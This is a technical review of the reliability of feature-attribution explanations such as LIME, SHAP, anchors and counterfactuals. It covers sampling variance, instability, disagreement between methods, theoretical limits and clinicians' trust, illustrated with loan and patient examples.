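Two analysts who explain the same loan refusal may get different lists of features for three reasons. LIME, Kernel SHAP and anchors draw random samples, so the difference may be due to chance. The analysts may have entered slightly different inputs, such as an income before and after rounding. Or they may have used methods or settings that define a feature's contribution differently. Drawing more samples reduces differences due to chance, but not those due to inputs, methods or settings.

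### Chance

With LIME's default settings and unlimited samples, the patient's fever has a coefficient of +0.13. A real run draws a limited number of altered records, and the mix differs each time. The linear surrogate can't fit all four scores at once, so its coefficients shift with the mix. For $n$ samples, the standard deviation of fever's coefficient across runs is about $3.9/\sqrt{n}$:

| Samples | Standard deviation | Runs that give fever a negative coefficient |
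|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.39 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 0.12 | 15% |
| 5,000 (the default) | 0.06 | 1% |
| 20,000 | 0.03 | Almost none |

If the score were linear in the two symptoms, the surrogate would fit every record exactly, and nearly every run would give the same coefficients. The variation therefore comes from the combination of random sampling and a poor fit. It matters most when a coefficient is close to zero or to another feature's coefficient.

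Kernel SHAP's explanations also vary when it samples subsets of features. It doesn't need to sample for the patient, because it covers all four subsets, but the explanation can still vary with the background data. If the user draws 100 background patients at random, the patient's SHAP value of −0.5 for fever has a standard deviation of 0.15 across draws.

An anchor search can return different rules when several are about equally good. For example, "fever" and "cough" were about equally good when each symptom appeared in 96% of the perturbations. Fixing the random seed makes a rerun return the same explanation but doesn't make it more accurate.

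In *S-LIME*, Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021) ran LIME 100 times on one case from a breast-cancer dataset, asking for five features each time. Only three features appeared consistently, and their order changed. They used 1,000 perturbations and Lasso instead of the lime package's defaults, so most users may see less variation.

Tan, Tian and Li (2023), in *GLIME*, found that two LIME explanations of one image had a Jaccard index below 0.4, where 1 means identical, even with 16,384 samples each. They attribute this to the kernel, which gives less weight to samples that differ more from the original image. In an image with 20 superpixels, a typical sample has half of them removed, and their formula gives it a weight of about $10^{-70}$ at a kernel width of 0.25. Hardly any samples affect the fit, so the penalty on large coefficients dominates it. They propose sampling mostly nearby images instead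 of giving distant ones tiny weights.

But their diagnosis doesn't apply to the lime package's default settings. Their formula measures distance by the number of missing superpixels, while the package uses cosine distance, which gives the typical sample in this example a weight of about 0.5.

### What LIME's coefficients settle on

Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Explaining the Explainer*, worked out what LIME's coefficients approach as the number of samples grows. They assumed a linear model and training data that follow a bell curve in each column. They proved that the sampling error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, and their formula for the coefficient of column $j$ is equivalent to

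$$\beta_j = a_j\,\bigl(m_j^{\text{in}} - m_j^{\text{out}}\bigr).$$

Here $a_j$ is the model's own coefficient, and $m_j^{\text{in}}$ and $m_j^{\text{out}}$ are the column's kernel-weighted averages over samples inside and outside the range that contains the original value.

Suppose a model adds one point for every £1,000 of income, and the four income ranges have averages of £10,000, £20,000, £30,000 and £40,000. LIME compares being in the applicant's range with being outside it. For an applicant in the second range, the other three ranges average £26,667 if they have equal weights, so income gets a coefficient of −6.7 even though more income always raises the score. If the other three ranges instead have weights of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, their average is £20,000 and the coefficient is zero, so income disappears from the explanation although the model uses it.

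Garreau and von Luxburg demonstrated this with the model $10x_1 - 10x_2$ and eight columns that the model did not use. At a kernel width of 1, LIME gave the first two columns coefficients of 11.4 and −4.1, and the others about zero. At a width of 0.53, the second column's coefficient also fell to about zero. LIME found the right columns at the first width, but the sizes of its coefficients were a poor guide to the columns' importance in the model.

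This analysis weights samples by the distance between values. The lime package only counts how many columns fall outside the original range, so the kernel width makes no difference when the model is linear. The width still matters for models with interactions, as the change of sign in the patient's explanation showed. In their later analysis, Garreau and von Luxburg recommend large widths to avoid such sign changes, but large widths make the explanation less local.

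### Setting the sample size and adding intervals

Zhou and colleagues' method, S-LIME, uses a statistical test to decide how many samples to draw. At each step, Lasso adds the feature most correlated with the part of the output that the surrogate has not yet accounted for. S-LIME tests whether the leading feature would probably still beat the runner-up in a fresh sample. If not, it increases the sample size from $n$ to

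$$n' = n\left(\frac{z_\alpha}{z_p}\right)^2,$$

where $z_p$ is the observed lead, measured against its expected variation between runs, and $z_\alpha$ is the lead the test requires. A lead half as large as required calls for four times as many samples.

The patient's two symptoms, fever and cough, have equal coefficients, so no number of samples can reliably rank one above the other. S-LIME therefore needs an upper limit on the number of samples. If a user requests a single feature, S-LIME would still pick fever or cough by chance, although it would be more useful to report that they are tied.

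Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Post hoc Explanations*, instead put intervals around the numbers. Their methods, BayesLIME and BayesSHAP, treat the surrogate's errors as random noise and use them to calculate a credible interval, a range that should contain the feature's long-run value with a stated probability. After $S$ initial samples, the number of further samples needed is

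$$G = \frac{4s^2}{\bar\pi\,(W/z)^2} - S.$$

Here $s^2$ is the surrogate's average weighted squared error, $\bar\pi$ is the average kernel weight, $W$ is the acceptable margin on either side of the estimate, and $z$ is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For the patient with equal weights, the squared error is 4 and the average weight is 1. A margin of 0.1 therefore requires about 6,150 samples in total.

Slack and colleagues tested the 95% intervals by calculating them from 100 perturbations and checking whether they contained the values calculated from 10,000. Across the datasets and image classes, they contained those values 91% to 97% of the time for BayesLIME and 88% to 98% for BayesSHAP. Even among images of the same handwritten digit, the number of samples needed for a given margin ranged from 200 to 20,000 at the stricter settings. A single default number of samples is therefore more than some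 inputs need and too few for others.

These intervals cover only sampling error. Two kernels that give the patient's fever opposite signs could both have extremely narrow intervals that do not overlap.

### Small changes of input

A refused applicant might reasonably expect much the same explanation if her income were £10 higher. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, measure this with a local version of the Lipschitz constant, which mathematicians use to limit how fast a function can change. If $e(x)$ is the list of attributions for input $x$, the measure is

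$$\hat L(x) = \max_{\|x'-x\|\le\epsilon} \frac{\|e(x)-e(x')\|}{\|x-x'\|}.$$

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola measure stability by finding the neighbour within distance $\epsilon$ of an input whose explanation changes most relative to the change in input. If moving an input by 0.05 moves the attributions by 0.5, the ratio is 10. Lower ratios mean more stable explanations, but there is no universal threshold for acceptable stability, so they use the measure only to compare methods.

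LIME and SHAP both gave stable explanations for a linear classifier with two features, but their explanations for a small neural network on the same data varied considerably between neighbouring points. In another test, adding slight noise to an image of a handwritten digit barely changed a network's predicted probability but greatly changed some explanations, including LIME's.

Random sampling can inflate this measure. If a rerun on the same input changes the attributions by 0.1, a neighbouring input 0.001 away can give a ratio of 100 even when the model behaves the same way at both inputs. Slack and colleagues improved stability on this measure by 53% on average by choosing perturbations more carefully, without using more of them, so some of the apparent sensitivity to inputs probably came from random sampling.

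Vascotto, Rodriguez and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond single-model XAI*, a workshop paper from October 2025, used a different score, which comes from *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?* (2024). It is the average rank correlation between an input's explanation and those of its neighbours. A score of 1 means that the features always keep the same order, and 0 means that the orders are unrelated. Vascotto and colleagues treat scores below 0.50 as highly unstable. They created neighbours by moving each input slightly towards a typical nearby record, and dropped any neighbour whose predicted class changed. The table gives the average scores for one neural network per dataset:

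| Dataset | LIME | SHAP | DeepLIFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.85 |
| Bank marketing | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.79 |
| Home-equity credit | 0.23 | 0.09 | 0.84 |
| Breast cancer | 0.56 | 0.17 | 0.98 |
| White wine | 0.54 | 0.36 | 0.93 |
| **Average** | **0.37** | **0.17** | **0.88** |

LIME and SHAP both averaged less than 0.50, although LIME passed on two of the five datasets. DeepLIFT's high scores suggest that the networks behaved fairly consistently around these inputs. SHAP's low scores are surprising, because exact SHAP values for a smooth network should hardly change when the input changes slightly and the background data stay the same. Sampling error may explain them, but the appendix with these results doesn't give SHAP's sample size or background data. The score also counts every feature equally, so it falls when features with negligible attributions swap places.

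An earlier test, *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models* (2021), produced a different ranking. SHAP was the most stable of three methods on the Lipschitz measure, for both logistic regression and naive Bayes, a simple probabilistic classifier. LIME appeared to be the least stable but gave the most accurate attributions. Stability alone is easy to achieve and doesn't make a method useful, since a method that lists income first for every applicant would be perfectly stable.

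### When the model itself is unstable

Explanations should sometimes change suddenly between similar cases. If a bank's model refuses everyone whose debt exceeds 40% of their income, debt matters in a different way to applicants at 39.9% and 40.1%. A method that gave both the same explanation would hide the threshold. Two cases can also get the same prediction for different reasons. A patient with only a fever and one with only a cough both score 5, the first because of the fever and the second because of the cough.

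Two theoretical results connect the stability of explanations to the stability of the model. For a version of LIME that works with continuous features, *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves that the Lipschitz ratio can't exceed the model's steepest gradient divided by $2\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the spread of the perturbations. A wider spread makes explanations steadier, but they then capture less detail about how the model behaves close to the input. Khan, Hill and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions*, prove a related guarantee for several methods, including SHAP. If the model is smooth between most pairs of nearby inputs, most pairs also get similar explanations.

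Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola argue that how stable an explanation should be depends on its purpose. An engineer debugging a model needs to see its erratic behaviour, including a network's reliance on background noise in one photograph. Someone using the model to learn about a disease or market may want an explanation that is more stable than the model and shows only the features that matter consistently.

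### How often methods disagree

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work. Twenty-two almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. Nearly all thought the raw numbers from different methods weren't comparable. They cared whether the methods agreed on the top features, their order and their signs.

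Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into six measures. Suppose one method attributes −0.30 to the applicant's debt, −0.10 to her income, +0.05 to her employment and +0.02 to her age. Another gives −0.25 to debt, −0.12 to employment, −0.08 to income and +0.01 to age. For the top three features, and then for all four, the measures are:

| Measure | What it compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
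| Feature agreement | Share of the top three that both lists contain | 1.00 |
| Rank agreement | Share in both lists at the same rank | 0.33 |
| Sign agreement | Share in both lists with the same sign | 0.67 |
| Signed rank agreement | Share in both lists with the same rank and sign | 0.33 |
| Rank correlation | Order of all four features | 0.80 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of pairs in the same order | 0.83 |

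The researchers compared LIME, Kernel SHAP and four gradient methods on tables, text and images. One dataset was COMPAS, which contains seven features of criminal defendants and a risk score for reoffending. For a neural network trained on it, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods gave negatively correlated feature rankings for multiple defendants. The methods agreed more on which features belonged in the top five, but any two lists of five chosen from seven features must share at least three.

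Disagreement was worse for a model that sorted news articles by topic. Most pairs of methods had a rank agreement below 0.1 for the top 11 words. But on images, LIME and Kernel SHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 and a feature agreement of 0.95. Both methods used the same superpixels, which may have removed much of the usual difference between them.

Random sampling can't account for most of this disagreement. Krishna and colleagues increased the sample sizes until the explanations stopped changing much, or used more samples than earlier work recommended. For the COMPAS dataset, Kernel SHAP covered all 128 subsets of features.

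### How people choose

In a separate study, 25 researchers and industry practitioners compared pairs of explanations for COMPAS predictions and said which they would rely on when the two disagreed. They chose Kernel SHAP in 67% of the disagreements that included it, and gradient times input, which multiplies each feature's gradient by its value, in only 7%. About a third of their reasons concerned a method's theory or publication date, and another third whether the explanation matched their intuition. Choosing by intuition is risky because an explanation that exposes a fault in the model, such as reliance on a patient's ID number, will often look wrong.

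Krishna and colleagues report that 12 of the 14 participants who had met the problem at work (86%) described either arbitrary rules of thumb or no way to resolve the disagreements. The other two suggested measures such as fidelity. But there are many such measures, and *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics* notes that the range of choices leaves users unsure how to proceed.

### Error, or answers to different questions?

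Some disagreements must be errors. Kernel SHAP and the permutation explainer estimate the same Shapley values when they use the same model, output and background data, so if their results differ by more than rounding, at least one is wrong. A surrogate that gives the patient a score of 4 when the model gives 2 is wrong about that patient, whatever question it was meant to answer.

Krishna and colleagues found that disagreement on the tabular data was similar or stronger for neural networks than for logistic regression. They suggest that complex models are harder to approximate, so different methods may be wrong in different ways. The same pattern could also arise because complex models can have more interactions between features, which let methods differ more without any of them being wrong.

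The gradient methods provide better evidence that methods can measure different things. On COMPAS, the plain gradient and gradient times input disagreed strongly for every model they were tested on, including logistic regression. For example, if a linear score is twice the income plus the debt, the gradients are 2 for income and 1 for debt, so income ranks first. For someone with an income of 1 and a debt of 5, gradient times input gives 2 for income and 5 for debt, so debt ranks first. Both rankings are correct, because the first shows which feature would change the score more per unit and the second shows which contributes more to the score compared with a feature value of zero.

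Sarpong and Commey extend this argument to attribution methods in general. They trace many disagreements between explanations to the value function, the reference or the choice of perturbations. They conclude that asking which explanation is correct is usually "ill-posed". On this view, the user first has to decide what to ask.

That seems right for most disagreements that remain after sampling error is small, but they can still do harm. One of Krishna and colleagues' interviewees saw a bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another. Both could be true if the explanations used different references, as with the SHAP values for the patient's fever. But a loan officer who sees only the two signs can't know this, and may give the applicant a false reason.

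### Combining explanations

Averaging several runs of one method reduces sampling error, as drawing more samples does, but averaging different methods is harder to justify. In *Multi-criteria Rank-based Aggregation for Explainable AI*, Chatterjee, Colombo and Raimundo (2025) combine feature rankings from LIME, SHAP and anchors, giving more weight to methods that score well on complexity, faithfulness and stability. Their main goal is for the combined ranking to avoid the worst score on any of these measures. To include anchors, they rank a feature higher when fewer people in the dataset meet its condition in the anchor rule. A rare condition therefore gets a high rank even if it did little to raise the rule's precision.

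Averaging the patient's two SHAP values for fever, +1 and −0.5, gives +0.25. This is a valid SHAP value, but it compares the patient with a reference group that is half healthy people and half background patients, which is not a comparison anyone asked for. An average of LIME and SHAP values usually has no such interpretation.

Vascotto and colleagues instead train a neural network, a random forest and a nearest-neighbour classifier, explain each with a method suited to it, and average the results. They left out LIME and SHAP because those methods are unstable. Features that matter in all three models may be a better guide to the data, but a refused applicant needs to know about the model used to refuse her. Averaging can also hide strong effects, as the researchers acknowledge, because attributions of 1, 1 and −2 average to zero.

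*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training the model so that explanation methods agree more. This could help a bank that hasn't yet chosen a model, but it can't explain decisions an existing model has already made.

For an existing model, explaining similar people as a group can help. Among people with a cough, fever always lowers the sickness score by 3. If all of LIME's perturbed samples and SHAP's background patients have a cough, LIME gives fever a value of −3, and SHAP gives it a value between −3 and 0, depending on how many background patients also have a fever.

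## What can a feature attribution not tell you?

An attribution can be exact, come out the same on every run, and still mislead people. With a healthy person as the reference, the patient's fever has a SHAP value of +1, yet the score rises from 2 to 5 when the fever goes. Someone who took the value to mean that the fever adds 1 to the score would expect the score to fall to 1.

### Credit is not the effect of a change

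Fever's attribution of +1 is the average of its effect without a cough, +5, and its effect with one, −3. This patient has a cough, so curing the fever would reverse only the −3 and raise the model's output by 3. A reader who saw only the +1 could wrongly expect the output to fall, and could make the same mistake with LIME's default coefficient of +0.13.

A value of zero is also easy to misread, because the feature can still affect the score. If each symptom occurs independently in a quarter of the background patients, both get a SHAP value of exactly 0, but removing either one would still raise the score by 3. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) cites a study of cancer trials that treated Shapley values close to zero as a sign that an eligibility rule had no effect on patients' survival.

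The sign of a SHAP value can mislead even when the model is linear. Suppose every £1,000 of debt lowers an applicant's score by one point, and the average applicant owes £10,000. Someone who owes £4,000 gets a SHAP value of +6 for debt, because she owes £6,000 less than average. More debt would lower her score, despite the positive value.

These mistakes concern what the model would do with a different input, not what would happen to the patient. A drug that brought down the fever would raise the sickness score to 5, but neither the model nor its explanation can show whether the patient would be any sicker. Sarpong and Commey call confusion between attributions and causal effects a major source of misinterpretation in high-stakes fields. Attributions describe causes in the world only under assumptions about how the data arose, which researchers rarely state. For example, an attribution may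 link a treatment to a higher predicted risk of death because doctors reserve that treatment for the sickest patients.

### When an attribution is no better than a guess

Bilodeau and colleagues prove that when an attribution method is complete and linear, even a careful reader cannot, in general, work out from its attributions how the model would respond to a change. A method is *complete* if the base value and the attributions add up to the output, a property Lundberg and Lee call local accuracy. It is *linear* if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, a feature's attribution depends only on that feature's function. SHAP and integrated gradients are both complete and linear.

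Even in a model with one feature, the attribution and the slope can have opposite signs. Take $f(x) = x^2 - x$ at $x = 1$, with background values that average 0 and whose squares average 0.6. The model's output is 0 and its average output is 0.6, so every complete method gives the feature the difference, −0.6. But the slope at $x = 1$ is +1, so a small increase in the feature raises the output.

The attribution compares the model's output for this input with its outputs for other inputs, which can be almost anything. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for any behaviour near the input and any attribution, there is a model with both. The applicant's income can therefore have the same SHAP value in a model whose output rises with income as in one whose output falls.

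Suppose someone sees only the attribution and uses a rule to decide whether the model is of the falling kind. The rule's sensitivity is its chance of flagging a falling model, and its specificity is its chance of not flagging a rising one, each in the worst case. The theorem states that

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}.$$

If the rule flags each falling model at least 80% of the time, it also flags at least one rising model at least 80% of the time. In the worst case, it is no better than a coin weighted to flag any model 80% of the time.

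The theorem has two main assumptions. First, the feature must be able to take many values around the input, and some of the background data must lie outside the range that the question is about. Second, the family of possible models must include simple functions made of straight pieces, as neural networks of ordinary size do. The theorem does not cover the sickness score, because each symptom has only two values.

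A guarantee that must hold for every possible model is demanding, so Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at averages. They took models of the form $ax^n - x$, with $a$ drawn from a bell curve, and concluded that the attribution at $x = 1$ has the wrong sign between a quarter and half of the time. That range is right if the background values average zero, but their statement of the result omits this condition. Without it, the error rate can be much lower. For example, if $n$ is 2 and every background value is 0.8, the sign is wrong only about 2% of the time.

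Their experiments are better evidence about practice. They trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, five tabular and three image, and took 20 test cases from each dataset. They moved a feature up and down by as much as 10% of its range and recorded the model's outputs. Then they checked whether they could predict from the attributions which direction gave the higher output and whether the output was unusually sensitive to that feature.

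SHAP and integrated gradients performed about as well as guessing in almost every test. Plain gradients and a version of LIME that samples close to the input did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but on images every method was close to guessing. The questions were about small changes to the input, which favours methods that depend only on the model's behaviour near that input, but a refused applicant might well ask such questions.

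The theorem doesn't rule out every use of attributions. For a linear model, the user can find the effect of changing a feature by dividing its SHAP value by the feature's distance from its average. For any smooth model, a gradient correctly describes the effect of very small changes to the inputs. For larger changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model many times. If the output can't change faster than the inputs, about 20,000 runs are enough to check whether a 5% change in ten features moves the output by more than 1%, with no false alarms and at least a 90% chance of detecting a real effect. A question about one feature needs far fewer runs. A loan officer who wants to know whether an extra £5,000 of income would help an applicant can change the income and run the model again.

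### Irrelevant features that get credit

In *Explainability is NOT a Game*, Marques-Silva and Huang (2023) use formal logic to make a different criticism of SHAP. They start from sets of features whose values guarantee a prediction, whatever values the other features take. A set is minimal if removing any one of its features would break this guarantee. They call a feature *relevant* to a prediction if it belongs to at least one minimal set, and *irrelevant* otherwise. Each minimal set is like an anchor that holds for every possible input.

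Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, give a model with two yes-or-no features:

| First feature | Second feature | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the last row, the output is 1 as long as the first feature is 1, so the first feature is relevant and the second is irrelevant. If all four rows are equally common, the average output is 0.75 with nothing known, 1 with the first feature known, and 1.25 with the second known. The first feature therefore raises the average by 0.25 if it becomes known first and lowers it by 0.25 if it becomes known second, so its SHAP value is 0. The second feature raises the average by 0.5 if it becomes known first and leaves it unchanged if it becomes known second, so its SHAP value is 0.25. SHAP gives all the credit to the second feature, even though changing that feature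 alone could not have changed this output.

The argument began with *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), in which Huang and Marques-Silva proved that such cases exist. They later counted them in every non-constant function of four yes-or-no features. There are 65,534 of these functions and 16 inputs for each, or about a million cases:

| Problem | Functions with at least one such case | Share of all cases |
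|---|---|---|
| An irrelevant feature has a nonzero SHAP value | 99.7% | 75% |
| An irrelevant feature gets more credit than a relevant one | 61.7% | 10% |
| A relevant feature has a SHAP value of zero | 11.9% | 4% |
| An irrelevant feature gets the most credit of all | 1.9% | 0.2% |

Credit here means the size of the SHAP value, ignoring its sign. Marques-Silva and Huang emphasise the percentages of functions, which are much higher because a function counts if even one of its 16 cases is bad. Neither column is an error rate for real models, since training doesn't pick functions at random.

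They conclude that Shapley values are "fundamentally flawed" for explanation. This follows only if credit is supposed to measure relevance in their sense. In the two-feature model, learning that the second feature is 1 rules out the output of −0.5, so that feature helps explain why the output is above the average of 0.75. It is also "irrelevant" only in a narrow sense. It changes the output by 2 whenever the first feature is 0, and an auditor who wanted to know whether the model uses it at all would be wrong to ignore it. But a person who takes a SHAP value of zero to mean that a feature had no influence on the outcome will sometimes be badly wrong, even if the software makes no error.

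### Changing the value function

Létoffé and colleagues argued in 2024 that SHAP's value function is at fault and that Shapley's rule can be kept. Their replacement function gives a set of features a value of 1 if the set guarantees the prediction and 0 if it doesn't. In the two-feature model, the first feature then gets 1 and the second gets 0. They prove that a feature's new Shapley value is zero exactly when the feature is irrelevant. If a sickness score of 3 or more counts as "ill", the patient's fever and cough get one half each, because only the two together guarantee "not ill".

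The new values are never negative and don't show how far a feature moved the output. They are also harder to compute, because checking a guarantee can mean searching all possible inputs. Létoffé and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard even for some models whose ordinary SHAP values are quick to calculate.

A version that needs less computation runs the ordinary SHAP software on a modified model, which returns 1 if an input gets the same prediction as the one being explained and 0 otherwise. On six small decision trees with 112 inputs in total, SHAP gave an irrelevant feature more credit than a relevant one 43 times, and the modified version never did. Létoffé and colleagues acknowledge that the modified version isn't guaranteed to avoid the problem in other models.

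*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) describes a tool called nuSHAP, which can check the guarantee on a sample of inputs instead of all of them. Sampling makes it fast, but the result depends on which inputs are in the sample. If the sample is the training data and nobody else in it has the applicant's exact income, her income alone passes the test.

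A comparison of the top five features from nuSHAP and SHAP on 11 datasets found that their average overlap, on a scale from 0 to 1, ranged from 0 on handwritten digits to 0.84 on iris flowers. Its description of this as "essentially no correlation" is fair for the digits but not for the flowers, although the iris data has only four features, so the two rankings are bound to overlap. A low overlap shows that the tools measure different things, but not which one is more useful.

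The 2026 paper also gives examples of models with smooth outputs and continuous features, so the problem isn't limited to yes-or-no features. Létoffé and colleagues want researchers to reassess the most significant published conclusions that rest on SHAP. That seems right for conclusions about which features determined an outcome, but less necessary for studies that used SHAP only to divide the difference between a prediction and an average among the features.

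### What an explanation reveals about other people

The refused applicant may want to use her explanation to predict what the model would do with someone else, or with herself next year. Günther and colleagues propose a test of whether she can. Suppose she knows what kind of model the bank uses and what it predicted for her. Her explanation is *informative* if, for some finite random list of other applicants, it rules out at least one combination of predictions that was possible before she received it. Otherwise, it is uninformative.

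The results depend on how complicated the model might be:

| Explanation | Uninformative if the model might be | Informative if |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Any differentiable function | The gradient is limited in size and in how fast it can change |
| SHAP, with independent draws | A decision tree of any depth | The tree's depth has a known limit |
| Anchor | A decision tree of any depth, for a precision below 1 | The depth has a known limit, or the precision is exactly 1 |
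| Counterfactual found by a search | A decision tree of any depth, or any continuous function | The depth has a known limit, or the output can change only at a limited rate and the applicant knows the counterfactual's score |
| Counterfactual proved to be the nearest | | It is informative for all of these models |

The gradient fails because tiny ripples can change it. The function $x - 0.001\sin(2000x)$ never differs from $x$ by more than 0.001, so its output rises whenever $x$ increases by more than 0.002, but its gradient at zero is −1.

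SHAP values depend on much more of the model, so their failure is less obvious. With independent draws, the applicant's values depend on the model's average output and on its outputs for inputs that share at least one exact value with hers. If the features are continuous, almost nobody else has exactly her income or debt. As with anchors, a deep enough tree can therefore give the other applicants any predictions without changing her explanation. So can a sum of deep trees that each use one feature. In that case, her SHAP value for income correctly shows what £30,000 contributes, but £30,001 could contribute something quite different.

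A counterfactual found by a search describes only one input. Even if the applicant would have got the loan with an income of £45,000, a complicated model may still refuse her at £46,000. A counterfactual that is provably the nearest is more useful, because every closer input must lead to a refusal. Günther and colleagues point out that practical tools search by trial and improvement, so they can't prove that a counterfactual is the nearest.

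Extra information can extend an ordinary counterfactual from a single input to a range of inputs. Suppose the bank adds that the score at £45,000 is 0.1 above the approval threshold, and that a £1,000 change in income changes the score by at most 0.02. The applicant then knows that the model would approve her at any income from just above £40,000 to just below £50,000, if everything else stays as in the counterfactual.

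Günther and colleagues show that if a single explanation is uninformative, any finite number of them is also uninformative, provided that the anchors don't overlap. It is therefore risky to treat many local SHAP explanations as a description of the whole model.

The test is extremely strict, though, because it counts only conclusions that are certain. By that standard, someone who had seen a million of the model's own predictions could conclude nothing about the next applicant, since a deep enough tree can match all of them and still predict anything for other applicants. People often rely on weaker evidence. The positive results are also weaker than they look. Knowing that a tree's depth is at most 30 may not let the applicant conclude much, since such a tree can have over a billion leaves.

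Günther and colleagues accept that these explanations are useful for debugging and exploring data, where an engineer can check a hunch and a wrong one does little harm. They are concerned about legal and safety-critical uses, where people expect to be able to rely on the explanation. They recommend giving the recipient information about the model's complexity or stability along with the explanation.

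### Inputs that never occur

Changing one of two correlated features without the other can produce a case such as a 20-year-old with thirty years of employment. The training data contain no such cases, so the model's output for them may be arbitrary.

Suppose a lender's data record whether each applicant has a mortgage and whether she makes mortgage payments. The two always agree, and half of the applicants have both. The model gives a risk score of 1 to people with both and 0 to people with neither. With independent draws, SHAP also needs the scores for a mortgage without payments and for payments without a mortgage. The table shows three models that agree on every real applicant, with SHAP values for someone who has both:

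| Score for mortgage only | Score for payments only | SHAP value of mortgage | SHAP value of payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | +0.5 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | +0.5 |
| 3 | 0 | +1 | −0.5 |

In each model, the two SHAP values add up to 0.5, which raises the base value of 0.5 to the score of 1. The split between them depends entirely on how the model scores people who don't exist. In the third model, mortgage payments appear to lower the risk.

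Günther and colleagues prove a general version for two continuous features that always have the same value. They consider models that divide the possible inputs into a grid and give one output per cell. If the average output is known, SHAP values are uninformative about the predictions for real cases, because the outputs for cells without data can produce any SHAP values. The values become informative when the data are spread over the whole grid.

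LIME's samples for tables have the same weakness. A developer can therefore make explanations hide a feature that the model relies on.

The conditional value function avoids these inputs but has the problems described earlier. Another remedy is to treat closely related columns as one feature. The mortgage and the payments together then get +0.5 in all three models. This does not divide the credit between them, but the lender's data contain no basis for dividing it.

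### Using a model that needs no explanation

In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin urged people to stop using post-hoc explanations for high-stakes decisions. Günther and colleagues quote her objection that such explanations can be "misleading and often wrong". Any explanation simpler than the model must differ from it somewhere, and the recipient usually can't tell where. Rudin proposed instead using models that people can read directly, such as short lists of rules, small decision trees or scorecards that add up points for each feature.

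With a scorecard, the refused applicant can look up how many points she got for her income and how many she would get for a higher one. SHAP also works best on models of this kind, where each SHAP value is the applicant's points for a feature minus the average applicant's points for that feature. But anyone who has the scorecard can work this out without SHAP.

The usual defense of post-hoc methods is that they work with any model, so nobody has to give up accuracy to get an explanation. Rudin disputes that readable models are generally less accurate on tables with meaningful columns, which would include most credit records. A lender can test this by training a scorecard on the same data as its existing model and comparing how accurately the two predict. The defense is stronger for photographs, because a scorecard that assigned points to each pixel would be neither accurate nor readable.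 Learning that the bank should have used a different model also doesn't help someone whom the existing one has already refused.

Another possible reply is that full transparency is too much to ask. Peters (2024) makes this argument about AI in science in *Living with Uncertainty*, without addressing Rudin. Scientists always risk being wrong when they generalise from data, even without AI, so demanding full transparency before trusting an AI system may set an unusually high standard. This argument is more persuasive for a scientist, who can test a prediction against new data, than for an applicant who wants to contest one decision.

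Readable models can also be misread. A scorecard shows how the model uses income, but not whether a higher income would make someone more likely to repay. If two columns are nearly identical, the scorecard may use one and ignore the other, and a reader could wrongly conclude that the ignored column is unrelated to repayment.

Günther and colleagues conjecture that a model can have useful local explanations for every input only if the model is simple. This doesn't settle the matter in Rudin's favour, because a model can be simple in their sense and still be unreadable if the bank publishes it. For example, nobody could follow the weights of a large neural network whose output provably changes slowly, but its counterfactuals would also hold for similar applicants. A bank that can't match its current model's accuracy with a scorecard could instead limit how fast the model's output changes, and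 tell applicants that limit when it explains a refusal.

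## Do these explanations help people judge a model?

Independent studies find that explanations often make people more confident in a model, but less often help them predict what it will do, find its faults or make better decisions. *Trust* is how much someone believes a model, *reliance* is how often they follow it, and *accuracy* is how often their own decisions are right.

Suppose a bank's model judges 80 of 100 loan applicants correctly, and a loan officer working alone judges 75 correctly. If explanations lead her to follow the model every time, her trust and reliance go up, she probably works faster, and she gets 80 right. But she could have done as well by following the model without reading them. To do better than the model, she has to recognise some of its 20 mistakes. Researchers call it *over-reliance* when someone follows a model that is wrong.

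### What clinicians say about explanations

Most studies of trust in AI ask people how much they trust it. *Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?* (2025), a meta-analysis, reviewed 90 studies, of which 60 measured trust with surveys or questionnaires and 30 used other methods, such as interviews and observation.

In *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, Brown, Oguss and colleagues (2026) surveyed 39 nurses and physicians at two US academic medical centres. The participants reviewed five realistic but synthetic patients whom a neural network had flagged as at high risk of dying or needing intensive care within 24 hours. For each patient, they saw an attribution from integrated gradients, a counterfactual and an anchor. They rated their agreement that each explanation had increased their trust in the prediction, from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree).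 The averages were 0.54 for attributions, 0.37 for counterfactuals and 0.30 for anchors. Attributions also got the highest ratings for helping clinicians understand the model, and 18 of the 39 wanted to see several types of explanation together.

An expert had checked that all five patients looked high-risk, so the participants never faced an obvious false alarm. The study also had no comparison group that saw only the predictions. The ratings are useful for choosing a format that clinicians will accept, but an explanation that raises trust in a correct prediction might also raise trust in a wrong one.

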